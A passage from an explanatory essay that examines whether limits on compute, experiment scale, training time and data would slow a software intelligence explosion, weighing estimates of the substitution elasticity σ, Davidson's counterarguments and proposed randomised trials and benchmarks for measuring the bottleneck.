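They also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth. Its compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training had improved about threefold. In logarithmic rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1, so

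r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A third of that is 0.32. Even if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, the result after the cut would be only about 0.67.

Other choices lead to the opposite conclusion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden got a central value of 1.2, because they gave labour a weight of one-half and included capability gains that Ho and Whitfill left out. With a weight of one-third, it would have been 0.8. Whether the model predicts an explosion can therefore depend on the weight given to labour, which outsiders have to infer from incomplete accounts.

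### Doing more with the same experiments

Sceptics often borrow a value of σ from other industries. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, at which progress could become at most about six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that such estimates usually come from places where the amount of labour per machine varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. Studies over longer periods also tend to find a σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. The economists also counted workers without considering what would happen if those workers became much smarter or faster.

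Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum speed-up is lower.

One reader of Davidson's article suggested testing σ against history. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million, and research labour by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were as low as 0.7, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that more chips would be almost worthless, yet laboratories keep buying them. Davidson agreed that this counts against a low σ between labour and raw compute. But he thought it was weaker evidence about experiments close to the size of the main run, because their number has not grown in the same way.

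Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. If a laboratory can learn from runs at 0.01% of full scale instead of 1%, it can do 100 times as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, also worked in models thousands of times larger.

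But small runs have also misled researchers, as they did with OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Researchers who rely on small runs can miss methods whose advantage grows with scale. Whitfill and Wu say that a fixed advantage, such as learning from runs a thousandth of the size, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

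Davidson replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck argument, but growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown by making methods that work better at larger scale more valuable, a benefit that a laboratory with no new chips would lose.

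A laboratory could also save chips by choosing its experiments better, although some research labour, such as writing the code for a test, is worth little without chips to run it. If one idea in 20 works, a researcher who always picked the right one would need only a twentieth of the experiments. Researchers can also stop a test early once the result is clear, or design one test to answer several questions. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

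AI systems show some of this judgement. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions, the agents chose and tested their ideas badly. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates judgement from programming skill. One AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. They get 40 hours on a single H100 chip, so a system that wastes its experiments can't compensate with more compute.

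Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as software improves. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and its best model takes 100 units to train, so it can run ten full-size experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a model of the same ability takes 50 units, and the laboratory can run 20. But it will also use the better method to train its next model, which again takes 100 units, so it can still run only ten experiments at the new frontier. Experiments that need less compute therefore help only if tests on models at last year's level still show what will work in this year's.

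Some improvements need few experiments or none. A programmer can often check a faster kernel in seconds, and a better harness can help a trained model without further training. Davidson argues that the bottleneck would stop the laboratory only if it blocked every such route. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that progress may come in a temporary spurt if AI systems can improve only some parts of training, or if those parts are already close to their limits.

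A laboratory with fixed chips would save no compute by having AI researchers work through all of an experiment's arithmetic themselves instead of running it. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 200 billion FLOP to write one token, so writing down the result of a single multiplication would take at least that much, when a chip can do the multiplication in one FLOP. Davidson mentions the idea as a toy example to show that labour can replace compute in the extreme.

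Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block the early stages of an explosion, but could well do so after software has improved by a few factors of ten. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. But even within his preferred range, the value of σ makes a difference fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only ten times as fast at σ = 0.83. Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR, don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

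### The months a training run takes

Even if a laboratory could run enough experiments, it would have to wait about three months for each new model to train. More researchers can't directly shorten a training run, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't spread the run over more chips.

The laboratory can shorten its runs by making training more efficient. Suppose each new model finds methods that make training four times as efficient. If the laboratory puts the whole gain into better models, every run still takes three months. After four runs and a year, its latest model would have 256 times the effective compute of the original. The laboratory could instead use a factor of two to shorten each run and the other factor of two to improve the model. The next four runs would take about six weeks, three weeks, 11 days and six days. The laboratory would finish all four in under three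 months, but the last model would have only 16 times the effective compute of the original.

Training time therefore doesn't have to prevent acceleration, but whatever part of each gain goes to shortening runs can't also go to improving the model. The example also assumes that the laboratory finds each new fourfold gain faster than the last. Some experiments have to run in sequence, because researchers need the result of one to plan the next. A discovery that needs 100 such tests, each lasting a day, takes at least 100 days, however quickly the researchers think.

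A laboratory can also avoid full training runs for a while by improving the same model several times through post-training or giving it a better harness. It can use the result within days or even hours. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence on the extent to which training time would slow an explosion.

### Running short of data

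Chan and colleagues also warn that text from the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This may matter less to a laboratory with no new chips, because developers need more text mainly when their training runs grow. A laboratory that can't enlarge its runs could keep using a similar amount. It would still need better data, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a model that is already more capable than they are.

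AI systems can write some of the training data, but producing good data can also take scarce compute. A model with 100 billion weights would use about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to write 20 trillion tokens, less than 1% of what xAI used to train Grok 4. But if only one token in 100 were good enough to keep, writing 20 trillion usable tokens would take about 4×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4's whole training run.

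Whether it helps for a model to write more depends on how well a computer can tell good work from bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers quickly, and AI research also has many such tests. In biology, a model may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore considers a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems keep getting better at improving algorithms while their other abilities lag behind. This would still count as self-sustaining progress in software, but it might do much less to make AI more capable in general.

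Data may be a weaker limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories may be able to keep producing data for post-training and automate much of the work. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build good training problems, and AI systems could help design better ones.

### Measuring the bottleneck

Cunningham and his co-authors avoid estimating σ by asking how much each improvement in AI raises a laboratory's research output, with all the existing bottlenecks in place. They measure AI with Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by more than 15%.

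Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a 16-point rise on the index. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising. Their calculation can't show how soon a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration once it began.

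Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing the improvements each team finds. Random assignment would solve a problem in the historical data, where the companies with the most chips may also have the best researchers. They also want systematic tests of how well methods found in small runs work in large ones.

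*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying both labour and compute at random, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest of the three options would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The survey would be quick, but it probably couldn't be used to estimate σ. With equal weights, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.46 times if it is 2. No manager could judge the effect that precisely. With 100 times the labour, the figures would be about 2, 10 and 30. The difference would be obvious only with a very large change in labour, which AI agents could make affordable.

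No published trial appears to have randomly assigned compute budgets to research teams. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and a year later *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still included such a trial in its list of desired evidence.

The nearest evidence comes from AI agents that chose how much of a compute budget to use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents and found that runs that used more of their budget tended to score higher. Across 312 runs, the correlation was 0.55 even when the agent and the model were the same. This doesn't show that a larger budget causes better results, because an agent may keep going when its search is already going well. The runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still did all 40 experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less compute.

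The software for a proper trial now exists. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI research agent a fixed compute budget for all data generation, training and testing. An experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else the same. Also varying the number of agents by a factor of 100 or more could give a direct estimate of σ for small models.

A trial on small models still wouldn't show whether experiments have to grow with the main training run. To find out, someone would have to test at full scale both the methods that teams had found with small budgets and those found with large ones. As Ho and Whitfill point out, very few organisations have enough compute to do this.
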